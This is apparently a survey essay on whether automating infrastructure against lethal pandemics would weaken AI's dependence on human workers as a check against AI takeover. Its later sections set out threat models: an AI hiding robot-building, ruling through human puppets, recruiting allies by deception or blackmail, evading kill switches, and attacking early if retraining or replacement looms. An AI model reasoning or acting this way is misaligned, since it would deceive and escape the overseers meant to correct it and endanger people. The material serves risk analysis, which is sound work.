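# Pandemic-resilient automation and the weakening of human labour as a check on AI

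## What would a lethal pandemic do to the workers who run infrastructure?

Pandemic-resilient automation is the use of machines, remote operation or robots to keep vital services going with few or no workers exposed to infection. In a deadly outbreak, automated equipment can keep running when workers are ill or at home looking after sick children. The worry about it comes from researchers who study the risks of artificial intelligence. They have described ways in which AI systems might gain lasting control over humanity's future against human wishes, with or without killing people, which is known as AI takeover. Several of them treat the need for human workers as one constraint on such a system, because power stations and chip plants stop when their staff die, refuse to work or walk out. The same need may restrain misuse, in which people use AI to do great harm or to seize power.

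So money spent on getting through a plague without workers might also remove a safeguard against AI. The questions are whether it would, how much of the safeguard would be lost, and whether the protection against disease justifies that loss. Biosecurity and AI-risk researchers have seldom discussed this with each other, and no published study appears to measure the trade-off. Much of the argument therefore has to combine findings from one field with inferences about the other.

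This section considers pandemics far more lethal than COVID-19 and at least as transmissible, in which going to work could be fatal. *Developing contingency plans to protect vital sectors in extreme pandemics*, by Mulhall, Ozbek and colleagues, puts COVID-19's reproduction number (how many people each case goes on to infect) at about a fifth of that of measles, and its fatality rate at roughly a tenth of Ebola's. The paper also notes that H5N1 bird flu, which has an average case fatality rate of about 50%, could start to spread efficiently between people. The likelihood of such a pathogen, natural or engineered, remains very uncertain.

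Vital workers matter most in a lethal pandemic. They are the smallest group who must leave home to keep food, water, power, communications and basic care running. This group is smaller than the "essential workers" of COVID-19, whom US executive orders defined so broadly that they numbered about 55 million. The biosecurity researchers Kevin Esvelt, Ben Mueller and Vaishnav Sunil complained in The Latecomer's *Essential Workers Need Essential Protection* that the federal list included clergy and school administrators.

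### From absent workers to failing services

Workers may be absent during a lethal pandemic because they are ill, have died, are in quarantine, are nursing relatives, or are afraid. Fear can empty a workplace even when few people are infected. During the 2014–2016 Ebola outbreak in West Africa, Liberia's rice yields fell by 12% nationally and by up to 25% in the worst-affected districts. Mulhall and colleagues, drawing on the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization, attribute most of the loss to fear of infection. Ebola killed a large share of the people it infected, but it infected far fewer people than influenza or COVID-19.

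Liberian rice farming depends on many workers at planting and harvest, so the percentages do not carry over to a power station, but the behaviour might. In their Latecomer article, Esvelt and his coauthors say it is safe to assume that, in a plague as deadly as the Black Death, most essential workers would prefer to stay home unless someone could reliably protect them. COVID-19 provides some evidence against this, since crews at some water plants, electricity control centres and factories lived on site for as long as a month to keep them running. But they were facing a disease that most working-age people survived.

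Industrial economies faced a mild version of this problem in 2020. American farm output fell by 2.6% that year alongside a labour shortage of 1.9%, and meat processing dropped by 40% at its worst. A third of US water utilities had staff shortages that affected their operations. Services kept running, but nobody knows how many absences would have stopped them. The Latecomer article suggests asking, for each sector, how likely it is to fail with 20%, 50% or 70% of its workers absent for one, three or six months, and says the answer would depend on spare capacity, maintenance needs and the level of automation. No table of such thresholds seems to exist.

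In *Physical Approaches to Civilian Biodefense*, Patel, Milton and colleagues (2025) described a model from the research organisation RAND that combined a near-worst-case pathogen with a near-best-case response by government and the public, to test whether existing equipment would be enough. They set the danger line at half of all vital workers incapacitated, a figure they called arbitrary. They reasoned that infrastructure can spare a small fraction of its staff, but that saving only a few per cent of workers would not keep it running.

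For a fast-spreading pathogen, Patel and colleagues assumed a doubling time of 3.43 days, the figure for COVID-19 in China's Hubei province after the January 2020 lockdown. They also assumed that the United States has 16 million vital workers, one of them infected at the start. Infections would then reach half the workforce, or 8 million people, in 3.43 × log₂(8,000,000) days, which is about 79 days. They assumed that a vaccine would reach the whole population 130 days after the first death, which is very fast by historical standards but about seven weeks too late to keep infections below half the workforce.

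The model's simplifications shift the date in both directions. Growth in infections never slows as the pool of uninfected people shrinks, which makes the date earlier. The model also assumes that everyone outside the vital workforce avoids contact beyond the household, that the authorities act at once, and that no vital worker stays away from fear or to care for family, all of which make the date later. The modelled pathogen kills everyone it infects. Patel and colleagues are not confident that this is biologically plausible, and they use it as a safety margin. The size of the workforce hardly affects the date, which depends on the logarithm of that size. Having 45 million workers instead of 16 million would move the date from day 79 to day 84.

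### The weak points

The most detailed study of which jobs would fail first is by Mulhall and colleagues, in a joint project of the Alliance to Feed the Earth in Disasters (ALLFED), a non-profit organisation, and the Oxford Biosecurity Group. Its quantitative half used a Monte Carlo model, which repeatedly draws each uncertain quantity at random from a plausible range to produce a spread of results. In the model, the protective equipment that the United States could get to its vital workers in the first three months fell far short of what they would need.

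For the other half, the team reviewed academic papers, industry documents and press reports on food, water, energy, telecommunications and the manufacture of protective equipment. They interviewed four people who had managed operations in vital industries, three academics and a specialist from a non-governmental organisation. They then held a workshop to compare possible responses by speed, feasibility, cost, likely effectiveness and whether people would stick to them. Eight interviews are few for five industries, and the study left out most of health care, logistics and fuel refining, so its findings on weak points are best treated as a good list of places to investigate.

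Control-room operators and technicians work close together, so one infection can send an entire shift into quarantine. Because replacements also take a long time to train, an energy company without a plan could run out of these workers within weeks. Nuclear plants also need refuelling every 18 to 24 months, which requires hundreds of specialists to work side by side. France gets 65% of its electricity from nuclear plants.

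Water utilities worry about their operators, technicians and drivers, and 40% of utilities had trouble hiring during COVID-19. Most data centres struggled to keep enough operators and technicians even before the pandemic. In one survey of data centres, over 70% of outages involved human error, which is more common when crews are tired and short-handed.

Food processing is vulnerable for a different reason. Its plants employ many people who work close together, in noise that makes them shout, which spreads an airborne virus. Farm workers often share vehicles and crowded housing, and many have no paid sick leave, so they have a reason to keep working while infectious. Lorry drivers meet fewer people on the job, but most regions get food from far away and cannot easily replace the drivers who bring it.

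A failure in one of these sectors can also cause failures in the others. Suppose so many control-room staff are in quarantine that part of the grid fails and water pumps in the area stop. Households without power or running water find it harder to stay indoors, keep their distance from others and wash their hands. Infections rise, including among vital workers, which leaves other utilities with fewer operators and makes further failures more likely. Patel and colleagues describe a similar loop that includes the government, since officials who are ill or cut off cannot organise a response.

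Mulhall and colleagues cite estimates for part of this cascade from research on American households that utilities disconnected during COVID-19. A national ban on water shutoffs could have prevented half a million infections, and a ban on all utility disconnections could have reduced infections by 9% and deaths by 15%. Both estimates are hypothetical, and both concern individual customers losing service while the system as a whole kept running. They support the claim that losing services increases infection. The claim that more infection then causes further service failures rests on reasoning about how few operators there are, and no one has observed the full cycle in a modern country.

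An older official survey shows that a failure in the electricity supply would spread furthest to other sectors. For *The Prioritization of Critical Infrastructure for a Pandemic Outbreak* (2007), the US National Infrastructure Advisory Council asked businesses in every critical sector which outside goods and services they could not do without. Most sectors, including the electricity producers themselves, put electricity among their top priorities, followed by telecommunications, fuel, transport and water. Backup generators reduce this dependence for as long as someone delivers the fuel.

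### How many people would have to keep working

Protecting 12 to 45 million people in the United States would probably be enough to prevent infrastructure collapse, according to *The four pillars*, an essay proposing a general defence against engineered pathogens. This range is commonly used, but its two ends match two quite different pieces of work.

Patel and colleagues base their figure of 16 million workers on a count made for the National Infrastructure Advisory Council in 2007. They report that the count put the most critical group of workers at 12 million, and that less critical groups brought the total to about 17 million. They raised these figures to 14 and 19 million to allow for growth in the labour force, then took a value in between. The count originally had a narrower purpose, as the government had asked which employees should be first in line for vaccines and other countermeasures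 in an influenza pandemic.

Mulhall and colleagues put the upper bound on the number of vital workers in the United States at 45 million. They multiplied American employment in each occupation by the share of its workers that the biosecurity organisation Blueprint Biosecurity and the consultancy Gryphon Scientific had judged vital. The total includes every worker in agriculture and health care and about two fifths of those in industry, services and the armed forces. It equals 82% of the COVID-19 essential workforce.

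To find a lower bound on the number of essential workers, Mulhall and colleagues modelled a minimal economy. Restaurants and shops close and food is delivered to homes, which leaves 5.7 million workers in food and agriculture. The water sector keeps all of its 110,000 essential staff, while energy and telecommunications keep half of theirs. Health care keeps one worker in five. The total is about 14 million, which is mildly reassuring because it is close to the old official count, reached by a different method.

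Health care accounts for nearly half of the gap between 14 and 45 million, with 3.3 million workers in the smaller figure and 17 million in the larger. Food and agriculture account for another 5 million or so. The range is therefore wide mostly because people disagree about how much of normal life to keep going, and better data on jobs would not settle that. The difference matters a lot for automation, because replacing nurses and fruit pickers is a very different project from replacing a few hundred thousand people in water and power.

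### What automation could mean, and who proposes it

Pandemic-resilient automation ranges roughly from moving workers away from infection to replacing them. Remote operation, in which people control equipment from off site, is at the modest end. Grid operators already open and close breakers many miles away, and many pumping stations have no permanent staff. A further step would be to let operators work from home or from separate, isolated rooms, so that one infection no longer removed a whole shift. This suits the control-room problem well, but it still requires human operators and makes them dependent on telecommunications, a sector with its own shortage of technicians.

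Specialised machines each do one job, such as cutting carcasses, milking cows, moving pallets or driving a lorry along a fixed route. They suit workplaces where many people repeat the same motions close together, so food processing and warehousing are the obvious candidates. They still need people to clean, unjam and repair them.

General-purpose robots, at the far end of the range, can do many different physical tasks and might take on the work that simpler systems can't. Repairing a burst water main or a failed transformer is a slightly different job each time, in a different place, and technicians are among the scarcest workers in the sectors reviewed above. If robots could do most of their work, infrastructure would need almost no workers who are exposed to infection.

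Preparedness plans may recommend remote working, but they rarely propose automating the work. The five priorities of Mulhall and colleagues are sharing out protective equipment, adapting workplaces, housing workers on site, attending to the most vulnerable workers, and preparing to meet basic needs if infrastructure collapses. They also advise letting as many people as possible work remotely, which is the closest they come to automation. Patel and colleagues list the common ways to keep vital workers from being incapacitated, including air cleaning, stay-at-home orders, respirators and vaccines, but they don't include replacing the workers. *The four pillars* lists protective equipment, physical barriers and sterilisation, early detection, and medical countermeasures. The Latecomer article mentions automation once, in a footnote, as a factor in whether a sector would survive.

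Timing probably explains much of why these plans omit automation. Mulhall and colleagues plan for the first three months of an outbreak and favour measures that cost little until a crisis. *The four pillars* aims for widespread protection by the end of 2027 on a budget of less than $1 billion. Automating the country's slaughterhouses and water utilities would take longer than that and cost far more.

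## Why would depending on human workers restrain an AI?

AI systems depend on the same people who would keep power and communications running in a lethal pandemic. AI models run on chips in data centres, and human workers provide the constant electricity, regular repairs and, every few years, replacements that the chips need. This reliance on workers, or labour dependence, might restrain even a hostile AI, because harming the workers would endanger the AI too.

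### The argument

In 2022 Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers on the dangers of AI, wrote that if humans lost a conflict with a very capable AI, everyone on Earth could fall over dead within the same second. AI Impacts, a research group that studies the long-term effects of AI, replied in a post that an AI that killed everyone this way would probably lose too.

An AI with long-term goals would have a reason to protect whatever keeps it running, because it can't pursue those goals once it stops. It depends on power stations, the factories that make their spare parts, and the makers of graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips on which most AI runs. AI Impacts puts the lifetime of a GPU at about five to seven years. The supply chain for new ones is among the most complicated in existence, with a few key companies at each step and the steps in different parts of the world. Engineers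 pass on much of the know-how through apprenticeship and experience rather than in writing, and other organisations have found it hard to copy. An AI that killed these people would eventually stop running as its equipment wore out.

The AI might try to learn all of this work first, but it would need to practise, since otherwise its future would depend on skills it had never tried. Capable robots would reduce this risk but not remove it. Most people have fully capable hands, yet they can't make a chip without long training. Practice would also be easy to see. AI Impacts thinks it would be much easier to find out whether a superintelligent AI is making semiconductors or maintaining its own grid than whether it is lying about its aims.

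An AI that still depended on human workers could act against people early, which would probably destroy it, or prepare for a long time while people could see it and might stop it. A grid without operators would probably fail within days or weeks, while a stock of chips could last for years, so electricity is the more urgent need, although chip-making is harder to replace. Pandemic plans mostly cover urgent needs like electricity.

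Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at METR, which evaluates AI models, defined the condition that such an AI would have to reach. In her newsletter Planned Obsolescence in January 2026, she described a self-sufficient AI population as a set of AI systems that, with their supporting infrastructure, could keep copying themselves indefinitely if every human suddenly died. The infrastructure includes the chips, the power supply, the industries that produce both, and robots to build and maintain it all.

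To manage without human workers, AIs would have to keep themselves running, repair and eventually replace their equipment, find new materials as old sources ran out, and prepare for hazards such as geomagnetic storms. Whether they could do this depends on what equipment people have installed as well as on how clever the AIs are. An AI that knew how to run a power station might still need people if they did all the physical work there and it had few robots to replace them.

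RAND arrived at a similar condition by asking what it would take to kill everyone. Vermeer (2025), in *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*, an article for Scientific American, describes how a scientist, an engineer and a mathematician set out to test a hypothesis: that no one can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat. They left aside whether an AI would want to kill everyone and asked only whether it could, through nuclear war, disease or deliberate heating of the climate. They thought nuclear war would leave survivors, and they could not rule out the other two. In every case, they concluded, the AI would need four things:

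- the objective of causing extinction;
- control over the physical systems that create the threat;
- the ability to persuade people to help it and to hide what it is doing;
- the ability to carry on without people to support it.

An AI that lacked any one of these would fail. The last is needed because killing most people would leave scattered survivors, and the AI would have to keep acting against them after society had begun to collapse. According to RAND's report, as quoted in The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025), the infrastructure AI currently depends on "would almost certainly shut down" by then.

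AI Impacts and RAND agree that an AI would have to manage without people before it could safely or successfully wipe them out, but their reasons differ. AI Impacts argues that an AI that values its future would not want to kill the people who maintain it. RAND argues that the AI could not finish killing everyone because it would break down first, a limit that applies even to an AI that doesn't care whether it survives.

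This argument may have a gap, though. Vermeer notes that some powerful greenhouse gases stay in the atmosphere for hundreds or thousands of years, so the heating would continue after the AI had stopped. The Sociable lists RAND's minimum requirements for that scenario, and they don't include running without maintainers. The AI would still need a great many factory workers beforehand, and it would have to hide the factories' purpose from them.

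An AI's dependence on human workers might prevent human extinction, prevent an AI takeover, or only give people time to notice a takeover attempt and respond. Writers often treat these as a single claim, but an objection that refutes one can fail to refute the others.

### Could an AI cause extinction while people still run its infrastructure?

A comment beneath the AI Impacts post complained that its author had never tried to solve the problem from the AI's position, and so had overlooked obvious ways to reduce the difficulties. A thought experiment from online debates about AI risk starts from that position. Everyone has died, and one AI, about as clever as the mathematician John von Neumann, is running on a single chip with a solar panel. It controls two crude robots, which it sends out to scavenge. Each chip and panel they bring back runs another copy of the AI, and each robot they assemble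 from salvaged parts adds another worker.

Solar panels last 25 to 30 years, and chips might last for decades if the AI kept them cool and free of dust. It could find GPUs in ordinary houses and far more in abandoned data centres. At first it could not run anything like the semiconductor industry, but it would have a long time to work up to it.

An AI also would not have to copy the chip industry that people have built, which is designed to make chips cheaply and in bulk. Electron-beam lithography machines, for instance, draw a chip's pattern with a beam of electrons. They are far slower than the optical machines that leading chip plants use, but much simpler to build. An AI with no competitors and no deadline might fill square kilometres of warehouses with them, which no company would do.

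The usual answer is that without human workers, the power would go off within weeks. This is a good answer for an AI that needs a large data centre and the grid that feeds it, but not for one with its own solar panels. One sceptic who had made this argument conceded that an off-grid AI could rebuild, though slowly and painfully.

The starting conditions give better grounds for doubt. The thought experiment assumes that a mind as good as von Neumann's fits on one chip. If the first AI capable of this work needs a whole data centre, it would still depend on the grid. Each generation of robots built from scrap may also be less precise and reliable than the one that built it, and building them wears out the originals, so the number of working robots could shrink. Nobody has tried this, and estimates of whether it would work are mostly intuition.

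Still, the thought experiment weakens the AI Impacts argument. Before killing anyone, an AI would need only enough equipment to last until it could build its own supply chain, not control of the entire existing one. On Cotra's definition, an AI that would succeed in this way is already self-sufficient, even if people still staff every chip plant in the world. Counting automated factories would therefore not reliably show when human labour had stopped being a safeguard.

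Unwritten knowledge is another obstacle. In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, a debate with Cotra in the magazine Asterisk, the journalist Timothy B. Lee imagined that everyone in the semiconductor industry vanished and left the machines and textbooks behind. He thought the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the plants, because the thousands of specialists who know which settings keep a particular machine from going wrong would be gone.

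Cotra answered that companies may already have trained AI systems on that knowledge, because automating the specialists' work would be profitable. Alternatively, she said, the AIs may learn quickly by reading the textbooks, doing the job badly at first and improving by trial and error. Only the first answer requires people to have automated chip-making beforehand, and the second is harder to check in advance.

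An AI might avoid robots altogether. Cotra suggested that superintelligent systems in a data centre could direct people to do laboratory research towards tiny, partly biological machines that copy themselves. *AI-kills-everyone scenarios require robotic infrastructure, but not necessarily nanotech*, an essay on what an AI would need to replace humanity, explains that this route would let a hostile AI prepare quickly and in secret, and move its computation away from data centres that people can bomb or unplug.

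Lee accepted that a clever enough AI would probably find something, but thought it might take a new kind of technology and decades of work. According to the essay, many people think both this sort of nanotechnology and superintelligence are unlikely, which makes the combination even less likely. Living brains show that matter can assemble itself into a computer, so it is hard to call the idea impossible. If it were feasible, an AI could stop depending on human labour without anyone having automated a power station, and pandemic-resilient automation would make little difference.

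Each of these routes would be risky for the AI, so part of the AI Impacts argument still holds. An AI that killed everyone could not rehearse the collapse of civilisation or try again, and if it had misjudged how long its robots would last, nobody would be left to repair them. An AI that expected to exist for a very long time would therefore have good reason to wait until it was more confident.

### Could an AI take over while people still run its infrastructure?

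An AI could also take control first and end its dependence on human workers later. Holden Karnofsky, in Cold Takes' *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, defines defeat as a situation in which AI systems could kill, enslave or forcibly contain everyone. Of these three outcomes, only killing everyone would leave the AI without human workers. Cotra thinks it plausible that AI systems could take over and keep firm control while still relying on people for important physical tasks.

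The non-profit Existential Risk Observatory (2025) made this its main complaint against RAND in *Yes RAND AI could really cause human extinction*. Those who seize power rarely kill their subjects. In 1940, the Netherlands surrendered to Germany after the bombing of Rotterdam killed 1,150 people, about one in 8,000 of the country's 9 million inhabitants. The Observatory argues that once an AI was in control, it could cause extinction by any means and at any time, since it might have billions of years to do so.

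The comparison somewhat overstates the AI's power, because Germany had an army on Dutch soil to enforce its orders, while an AI without robots would need people to do that. But many rulers started with little force of their own. Stalin rose through alliances and a post in the party, and took charge of a state that other people had built and whose industry already worked. Someone who takes over a functioning economy doesn't need to replace its workers as long as they keep coming to work.

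Some people would help an AI for money. AI agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks with little supervision, already hire people. Krook (2026) argues in *The AI Criminal Mastermind* that this lets agents act in the physical world before advanced robots exist, because a person hired for an errand need not know its purpose. RentAHuman, a website that opened in February 2026, lets agents advertise jobs and pay for them. Semafor reported in *AI agents turn to humans for manual labor tasks* that an agent helping to run a convention noticed the beer was running out and paid someone to deliver more.

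Mehta and Deshkumar (2026), in *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans*, collected the 303 advertisements publicly visible on the site on 20 February. At least 99 came through channels meant for software, although people may have been responsible for some of those. The median pay was $25 per worker, and workers had no reliable way to tell whether their employer was a person or a machine.

This falls far short of staffing a power station. Workers could do more than nine in ten of the advertised jobs remotely, and 35 of the 37 jobs marked as complete had no recorded worker. But the study does show that software with a budget can recruit strangers for small tasks without telling them who they are working for.

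AI Impacts considered whether an AI might enslave or persuade the people it needed, and replied that the AI would have to win over all of them, when they are numerous, spread around the world and probably hold very different opinions. That would be a serious obstacle if the AI were asking them to do something new. But a technician who keeps the grid running already keeps data centres running, and doesn't have to approve of AI to do so.

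Labour dependence would stop a takeover only if workers learned that one was under way, agreed that the evidence was good enough, and stopped work together. They would also have to accept the harm a stoppage would do, since the same grid supplies hospitals, water pumps and their own homes. The hard problem of coordination therefore falls on the people rather than on the AI. This seems the most serious weakness in treating dependence as a safeguard against takeover, though none of the writers discussed here puts the point quite this way.

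Persuasion and threats could make that problem harder. Karnofsky expects that AI systems could recruit allies by deception or blackmail, or by sincerely promising to treat them better once the AIs are in charge. A few powerful allies, such as political leaders or the heads of AI companies, could do more to keep people working than a large number of hired strangers.

Lee and Cotra also discussed an arrangement in which people wear cameras and earpieces and an AI tells them exactly what to do. Specialist training would then matter less, because people would do the physical work using the AI's expertise. Lee thought this could be possible a decade or more before robots can do everything people do. He also thought, or at least hoped, that nobody would put up with it.

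An AI that ruled this way would remain vulnerable. *AI-kills-everyone scenarios require robotic infrastructure, but not necessarily nanotech* points out that an AI, unlike people, can't survive without electricity. It would have to protect a limited number of data centres from sabotage, air strikes and power cuts, with the help of people who might turn against it. Workers would keep some bargaining power after a takeover for as long as the AI needed them in large numbers. Cotra thinks this changes once the AI needs only thousands or hundreds of workers, because a small group of coerced people or willing defectors could then be enough.

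Dependence on workers might also save lives if an AI took over. Ryan Greenblatt, in Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, guesses that a takeover would lead to human extinction about 25% of the time and would kill about half of all people on average. Greenblatt calls the notes low-effort and speculative. One reason an AI might spare people is to keep human allies for a transitional period. However, a weaker AI may have to kill more people to be sure of winning. The AIs most dependent on workers are likely to be the weaker ones, so they would have a reason for restraint when human resistance threatens them most.

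### Would people notice in time?

Dependence on human workers might slow an AI takeover even if it can't prevent one. An AI that wants to do without people needs mines, factories and robots, which take time to build however clever the AI is. *AI-kills-everyone scenarios require robotic infrastructure, but not necessarily nanotech* agrees with AI Impacts that people would see ordinary robotic infrastructure being built and attack it before it was finished.

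The essay then sketches a way round this, in which an AI gains power in one country, rules through human puppets, and spends about a year building robots there, much of it underground. The essay says that hiding this would be difficult, because the robot economy would have to grow to roughly the size of the world economy. A year also seems very short for work on that scale, and the essay does not derive the figure.

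Secrecy may not be necessary, however, because people might watch all of this happen and find it unremarkable. Cotra expects AI companies, chip plants and equipment makers to automate their own work as soon as AI can do it, because this would make production faster and cheaper. She doubts that regulation, culture or physical bottlenecks would delay them by more than a couple of years. She also expects a period in which robots are everywhere, people still do scattered tasks throughout the AI production stack (everything needed to make and run AI), and nobody is sure how replaceable those people are.

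In such a period, an AI could openly practise tasks such as making semiconductors or running a grid, because its owners would be paying for the practice. People might see only a profitable company, although AI Impacts assumes they would be alarmed. Public spending on pandemic-resilient automation could make the warning signs a little harder to recognise, since governments would have an excellent reason to install some of the same machines and no cause to be alarmed by each new one.

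Other warning signs could fail. Karnofsky points out that human allies could rent servers and buy property in their own names, which would make it very hard for the authorities to spot an AI's base of operations. AI systems might also pretend to be doing their company's work while using its servers for something else. Karnofsky expects some warning signs, but compares the situation to civil wars and revolutions, in which people start fighting quite suddenly once they see a chance of winning.

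People also need to be able to stop a misbehaving AI once they notice it. According to Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026), companies can turn off individual servers, but a very powerful AI would run across many computers, so turning off one wouldn't stop it. Companies are experimenting with layers of defences that detect suspicious behaviour, stop the agents responsible and shut down the resources they need. Researchers don't yet know whether these would work on a system designed to evade them.

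Workers who could cut off an AI's power would be a crude backup if such defences failed. Cutting it off would be easier early on, while the AI ran at only a few known sites, than later, when it might mean blacking out whole regions.

The delay seems real, at least for an AI that has to rely on ordinary machines, but how people would use it is much less certain. Cotra suggests that observers could use it to look for the steps towards greater self-sufficiency that an AI would have to take if it tried to take over soon. Unusual steps would be easier to spot if someone kept track of what normal automation looks like.

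### How much depends on what the AI wants

The AI Impacts argument works best for a patient AI with long-term goals. Suppose an AI cares only about securing lasting control. Let *s* be the chance that it could sustain itself if it killed everyone today, and let *w* be the chance that it would reach lasting control by waiting. The AI does better to wait as long as *w* is greater than *s*, and dependence on human labour keeps *s* small. If *s* is 2% and *w* is 30% (both figures invented for illustration), waiting is much better for the AI than killing everyone now.

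But *w* can fall if the AI expects its developers to discover its aims, retrain it, or replace it next month with a newer model that has different goals. If *w* fell to 1%, the same AI would do better to attack at once, even with a 98% chance of destroying itself. Close oversight is worth having for many reasons, but it can leave an AI with less to lose by attacking. Offering the AI something worthwhile in return for cooperation would have the opposite effect, because it would give the AI a reason not to gamble at all.

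Automation raises *s*, which weakens the deterrent for both patient and cornered AIs. It might also raise *w*, if more of the replacement for human labour were going to be in place later. A patient AI could then have even more reason to wait, which would be good for people alive in the meantime but offers little reassurance about what happens afterwards.

An impatient AI, one that cares mainly about the next few months, would have little reason to worry about its chips wearing out in five to seven years, though losing electricity within weeks might still concern it. Greenblatt argues that impatience also makes takeover less likely, because much of the value could be gone before the takeover was complete and because an impatient AI would be more willing to accept a deal.

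In a related point, AI Impacts says that its argument doesn't apply to AIs without long-term goals, but that much of the usual case for fearing AI doesn't apply to them either, because it rests on the claim that an AI with almost any long-term goal has reason to gather resources and power.

Some AIs might want to kill people as an end in itself, or not mind dying in the attempt, and depending on human labour would give them no reason to hold back. AI Impacts compares this to murder-suicide among humans and accepts that it deserves attention. Greenblatt considers active motives to kill unlikely, and estimates about a 4% chance that they would lead to extinction if AI took over. RAND's requirement still applies, so the AI would probably break down before it had killed everyone, but it could kill a very large number of people first. RAND counted only complete extinction, so an attack that ruined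 both sides would not have met its standard.

Dependence on human workers would have to deter every rogue AI. Greenblatt notes that if there were many different rogue AIs, it would be more likely that at least one stood to gain from mass deaths.

Of the three claims, the one about extinction is the strongest. An AI that is patient, wants to survive and isn't about to be shut down has a strong reason to delay killing everyone until it can replace the people it needs. The claim that people would gain time is sound for AIs that must build ordinary infrastructure, provided someone is watching and willing to act. The claim about takeover is the weakest, because an AI that ruled people could keep using their labour.

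## How many people does AI need today, and how fast could that change?

In her 2026 Asterisk debate with Lee, Ajeya Cotra guessed that keeping today's AI systems running takes tens of millions of people. Lee did not dispute the number, but neither of them derived it. Cotra said she really wanted a detailed map of the AI production stack, showing how many workers, machines and power stations a population of millions of AIs needs, and how many people could die without affecting the AIs.

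### What people do along the stack

The stack begins with mining. Quartz supplies the silicon in chips, and copper and other metals go into the wiring, transformers and motors that the rest of the stack uses. Large machines do most of the digging and hauling, while people operate and repair them, survey the rock and handle explosives. Refiners purify the silicon, and furnaces melt it and grow it into large crystals. Saws cut the crystals into wafers, the thin discs on which chip plants build chips. Staff in refining and wafer-making set up each batch, inspect the results and replace worn parts.

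Lee suspects that machines already do most of the routine work inside chip plants. On this view, companies still need people mainly because the machines sometimes break, and only someone with very specific knowledge can fix them, often on a night shift. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the world's advanced chips, needs a lot of knowledge, since it manufactured 12,682 different products with 305 technologies in 2025. But an AI making chips only for itself could drop most of those products, so it would need less knowledge than TSMC has.

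Chip plants buy most of their lithography machines, which print patterns on wafers, from the Dutch company ASML. ASML's *2025 Annual Report* lists a workforce equivalent to more than 44,000 full-time employees, 5,100 suppliers and sales of 535 machines. That is over 80 employees for each machine sold, partly because ASML also services machines already in use. ASML engineers now use AI in the field to diagnose faults and plan maintenance, so each engineer needs to know less, but an engineer still has to be at the machine. When ASML planned to cut about 1,700 jobs in early 2026, Evertiq (2026) reported that the company would cut some leadership roles while manufacturing and customer support kept growing. So ASML seems to expect to need more people for hands-on work, at least for now.

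All these plants need electricity. TSMC uses nearly 10% of Taiwan's supply, according to Focus Taiwan, so its output depends on the same kinds of control-room operators and repair crews that would keep electricity flowing to homes in a pandemic. Data centres depend on these workers too. They also need technicians to replace failed parts and maintain the cooling, and builders and electricians to put up new halls. Installers have to climb poles and work in crawl spaces to lay the fibre-optic cables that connect data centres. Drivers, dockers and ships' crews move materials between stages, and even a self-driving lorry usually needs a person to unload it.

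Any count of the workers in the stack depends heavily on which suppliers it includes. If each of ASML's suppliers employed 500 people, a figure invented for illustration, together they would have about 2.5 million workers, more than fifty times ASML's own staff. Many of those workers would spend most of their time on orders for other customers. Clara Collier, who moderated the Asterisk debate, found it very hard to separate the chips and energy that support AI from the rest of the economy.

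The total also depends on how long the AIs have to last. Cotra's guess seems to cover a period long enough for their chips to need replacing. The guess could easily be several times too high or too low.

### Why a fall to thousands would matter

Cotra thinks takeover risk depends heavily on whether AIs need a million people, 100,000, 10,000 or 1,000, because a small workforce is easier to coerce or win over. Paying 1,000 workers $1 million a year each would cost an AI $1 billion a year, which many companies could afford. Paying 30 million workers the same wage would cost $30 trillion, roughly the annual output of the US economy. A smaller workforce is also easier to threaten or guard.

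A headcount can mislead, however, because workers' power also depends on how hard they are to replace. A million workers might have little power if an AI could replace them within a day, but a few hundred irreplaceable specialists might be able to stop the whole stack. Such a small group would also be easier to find and threaten. Any map of the stack would therefore need to show each group's size and how long it would take to replace.

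Cotra and Lee disagreed about whether thousands of people could ever be enough. Cotra imagined millions of robots doing most of the physical work and a few thousand people doing the rest, like the workers in a highly automated factory who pick things up and put them down. Lee thought the remaining tasks were too scattered for that. If the stack needs something from a mine in Chile, someone has to be at that mine to do whatever the machines can't, and the same is true of many other places. Lee was unsure whether the number of people needed was in the millions, tens of millions or hundreds of millions.

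### Adequacy, parity and supremacy

In Planned Obsolescence, Cotra describes three thresholds that a sector would cross as it came to need people less. She asks how much output the sector would lose if every human stopped working in it. Here, *h* is that loss, and *m* is the loss from removing the AIs and other machines.

| Threshold | Condition | What it means |
|---|---|---|
| Adequacy | *h* is below 100% | Machines alone can produce something, however slowly |
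| Parity | *h* is smaller than *m* | Losing the people would hurt less than losing the machines |
| Supremacy | *h* is below zero | Output would rise if the people left |

The two losses don't have to add up to 100%, because people and machines make each other more productive. If farmers had to give up their machinery, yields would probably fall by well over 90%. But if the farmers left, yields would fall by 100%, so farming has not reached even adequacy after centuries of mechanisation. Chess is at the other extreme, because a computer playing alone wins more games for the same money than one with a human partner.

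Cotra expects AI research and the whole stack of AI production to set the pace for other sectors. When she wrote the post, she thought AI research would reach adequacy within a couple of years, parity perhaps a couple of years later, and supremacy within another year. The resulting AIs could probably learn skills such as mining, electrical engineering and controlling robots from far less data than current systems need. Reaching adequacy in production would then mostly require installing AI in enough places and building enough machines for it to control. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, she said she expected AI to beat the best human experts at all remote work in the early 2030s. Perhaps a year or two later, AIs might be able to do everything needed to make more AIs.

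Adequacy in production is close to self-sufficiency, but a stack that could produce something without people might still not produce enough to replace its own worn-out machines, and would then run down. It might also be hard to tell when a stack had become adequate. Cotra points out that no company would hand its research over to AIs that could only just manage it, so people may not notice when AI research becomes adequate. Chip plants seem likely to have the same problem, since no owner would remove the staff just to measure how far production fell. AI's dependence on human labour could therefore stop protecting people from extinction some time before anyone knew.

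### Ten years or fifty?

Cotra thinks self-sufficient AI is more likely than not to arrive within ten years. Lee gives it less than a 10% chance within twenty years and a 10–20% chance of never arriving. Lee's median estimate is fifty years. They disagree little about how clever AI will be. Lee would not be surprised if AI had the cognitive abilities it needs within ten years, but doubts that there would be enough good robots for it to control.

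One reason is that robots struggle to match human hands, which have many touch sensors and can make very precise movements. Picking something up without crushing it requires precise control of force, which is much harder for robots than dancing. Collier brought up roboticist Rodney Brooks's argument that engineers lack the sensors to record what a hand feels, so they can't collect the data to train robots on. Others reply that robots could use different senses, as self-driving cars use lidar and radar to make up for the limits of their cameras.

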